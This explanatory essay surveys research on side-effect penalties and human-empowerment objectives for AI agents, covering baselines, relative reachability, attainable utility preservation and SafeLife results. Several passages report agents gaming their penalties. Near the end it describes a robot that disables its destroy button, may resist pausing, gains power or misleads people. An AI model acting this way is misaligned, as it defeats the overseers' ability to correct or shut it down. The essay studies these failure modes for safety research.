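A badly chosen baseline can give an agent new reasons to misbehave. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in their sushi world, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. But if the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

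The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, solves this problem. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline causes a different problem if the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent can collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty, which researchers call offsetting.

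*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise baseline to prevent it. This baseline compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and putting it back would count as a new impact. Since a vase on a belt doesn't break immediately, the agent also has to simulate what would happen later if it took the action and then did nothing.

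The stepwise baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot leaves the house to go shopping, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. In this case the designers want the robot to offset its earlier action by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to the baseline in which the agent never acts.

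### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, is the average amount by which states of the world have become harder to reach:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x, and each step needed to get there multiplies it by a discount such as 0.99, so a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. Without the discount, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching x. The "max" makes the formula ignore states that have become easier to reach.

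In the room with 16 positions and a vase, an agent that breaks the vase can no longer reach 16 of the 32 states, so without the discount the penalty is 16/32, or 0.5. Breaking the vase raises this penalty, although it would lower an empowerment penalty.

The penalty also grows with the amount of damage, although not by much. With two vases, breaking one gives a penalty of 0.5 and breaking both gives 0.75. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds less than 0.5 in total.

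Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent for 10,000 episodes in each small world and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant that the agent behaved as they wanted, and 0 meant that it had the side effect they were testing for. In the world where the short route traps a box in a corner, an agent with no penalty scored 0. With relative reachability it scored close to 1, whichever baseline they used. With a simpler penalty that depended only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state, it scored 0. The agent couldn't get back exactly to that state by either route, so it received the maximum penalty for both.

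The sushi world showed how much the baseline matters. The agent scored 0.8 with no penalty, but 0 with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its baseline. These worlds were small enough to compare every pair of states, which would be impractical in a real office.

Relative reachability wouldn't discourage a robot from walking up to the power button. The robot can walk away again, so it loses no states, and the penalty doesn't reflect how much easier it has become to cause a blackout. (With the discount, every move is penalized slightly for taking the robot further from some states, but a step towards the button is penalized about as much as any other.) If the button worked only once, the robot would be penalized for pressing it. But in a world with 16 positions and the power either on or off, the penalty would be 0.5, the same as for the vase. Krakovna and colleagues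 suggested giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback. That should help with the blackout, but somebody would again have to tell the agent what matters.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper, measures impact by goals instead of states. Designers choose some extra reward functions, which can be random, and penalize the agent for changing how well it could do on them:

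penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing, so the baseline is the stepwise one. λ is the penalty's weight. Dividing by the total of Qᵢ(s, ∅) makes the penalty independent of the units of the extra rewards.

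The agent doesn't have to pursue the extra goals, which are included because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with any goal that needs a clean floor. If the agent preserves its ability to achieve a varied set of goals, it will probably preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too, even though nobody has specified it. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

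Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it can discourage a robot from moving within reach of the power button. Suppose one extra goal gives a point for every step the power is on, and another gives a point for every step it is off. With Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996, a point per step forever is worth 250 points. If the button works only once, pressing it changes the first goal's value from 250 to 0 and the second's from 249 to 250. Dividing by the total gives a penalty of about 0.50. Taking the last step up to the button only brings a possible blackout one step closer, so the penalty for it is about 0.002.

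The penalty for approaching is tiny because the robot could have walked there later anyway. It would be much larger if the button were behind a door that was about to lock for good and the robot slipped through. But a lamp switch would get exactly the same penalties if the two goals concerned a lamp. Blacking out a million homes is penalized more only if the extra goals give the homes more weight, or if the blackout also interferes with other goals, for example by stopping the robot from recharging. Turner and colleagues criticized empowerment for depending too much on how designers encode the agent's actions, but their own measure depends on which goals designers include.

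In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on the green cells, which were easy to destroy. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

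They used a single extra goal, which they didn't design by hand. In the basic set-up, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The extra goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could do on this goal, and 3.9 million learning its main task with the penalty in place.

In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. On the other three tasks it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects, and on one of them it earned less reward. A crude penalty for changing any cell from its starting state prevented more side effects on two of those three tasks, but with it the agent usually earned no reward when cells appeared at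 random. The agents played on the same maps they had trained on. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

These results are encouraging for a goal that amounts to an arbitrary number. But the researchers didn't test influence, because they scored damage to green cells, not whether the agent had put itself in a position to cause more.

### What remained difficult

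*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* questions the assumption that doing nothing is safe. A cleaning robot can usually stop without harm, but a car on a highway can't. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if a car on a winding road would crash whenever its driver did nothing, the crash becomes the baseline, so a robot driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

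Penalizing impact also causes problems in chaotic environments. If small movements eventually change the weather, an agent that predicts well will see a large impact in everything it does. It won't act at all if the penalty for impact is heavy, and it may cause serious harm if the penalty is light. Making the agent worse at predicting would help, but it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

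The size of an impact also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing the toxic waste. Designers could put values on different kinds of waste, but then they would again have to list what matters.

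The paper also gives a reason to doubt that designers can find a safe weight by starting high and gradually reducing it. The useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. One suggestion is to treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person for guidance, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty for language-model agents, using the scores of weaker AI overseers and automatically adjusting the penalty's weight after each action.

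### Empowering people instead

The 2025 proposal to treat a robot's low empowerment as a warning sign assumes that a robot with more options is safer. It is easier to argue that people are safer when they have more options. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes their proposal as a combination of three rules based on empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high.

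An injured or imprisoned person can bring about fewer outcomes, so a robot following this rule has a reason to prevent injury and imprisonment, even if nobody has defined "harm" for it. Because empowerment is hard to compute, later researchers used substitutes. In 2020, for example, Du and colleagues used the variety of final states a person could reach.

Helping one person can also hurt another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the computer-generated worlds tested.

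Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried to deal with this by designing a measure for whole groups. They also replaced channel capacity with the ability to achieve goals:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)²

V(s, g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, given their limited rationality and what other people are likely to do. The robot doesn't guess which goal the person has. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results at 50% each, has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore favors reliable options over a larger number of uncertain ones.

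To combine people's power, the robot adds up one divided by each person's sum of squares and tries to keep the total low. A person with two certain options contributes 1/2, and a person with one contributes 1, so reducing someone from two options to one adds 1/2 to the total. The robot can't make up for this by giving more options to one other person who already has two, because that person's contribution was only 1/2 to begin with.

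Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximize this measure, since the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power. Their robot chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. They tested it in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from the place they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it hadn't been told where the person wanted to go.

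"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a key as an example of something a robot might be safer without. Here the robot needs the key to help. The objective counts only human power, so it doesn't stop the robot from gaining influence, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it could do research and share findings that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them cooperate.

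The robot may even resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised measure from a list of formal requirements and analyzes a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. Under most assumptions, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive the person of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will use either button too often or rates its help as too valuable. This is a serious objection to the approach as a safety measure, because the higher a robot's estimate of its own usefulness, the stronger its reason to stop people from pausing it, and that estimate could be wrong.

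Some other predicted behavior is more attractive. The robot would avoid offering so many choices that people make mistakes, and would sometimes check before obeying an order. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and lose little by waiting, it would ask for confirmation once. These predictions come from simplified mathematical cases. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, partly because a robot might learn an inaccurate but convenient model of the world and overestimate how much power people have.

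Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer the clearest argument for measuring goals instead of channel capacity. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot gives them a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals and blocks everything else. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, or 3 bits, so their empowerment over three steps is 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps. Counting the case where they never achieve one, there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized human empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would achieve nothing they wanted. The power button problem therefore also arises when a robot maximizes a person's empowerment instead of its own.

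Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also proved that the two measures are connected through "goal revelation", their term for the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens. Power measured by goals sets a lower limit on goal revelation, and empowerment sets an upper limit. But high goal revelation doesn't mean that people get what they want. If somebody rewired a control panel so that each button did another button's job, an observer could still work out the user's goal from what happened, but the user would never achieve it.

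They then compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 57.8% of the time. Goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by goal-based power agreed only 41.8% of the time. These environments should have favored agreement, because every outcome was someone's possible goal and no controls were rewired.

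Goal-based power avoids the problem of the board of switches, but only if the list of possible goals is good. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of power could manipulate the choice of goals its score depends on. They don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.
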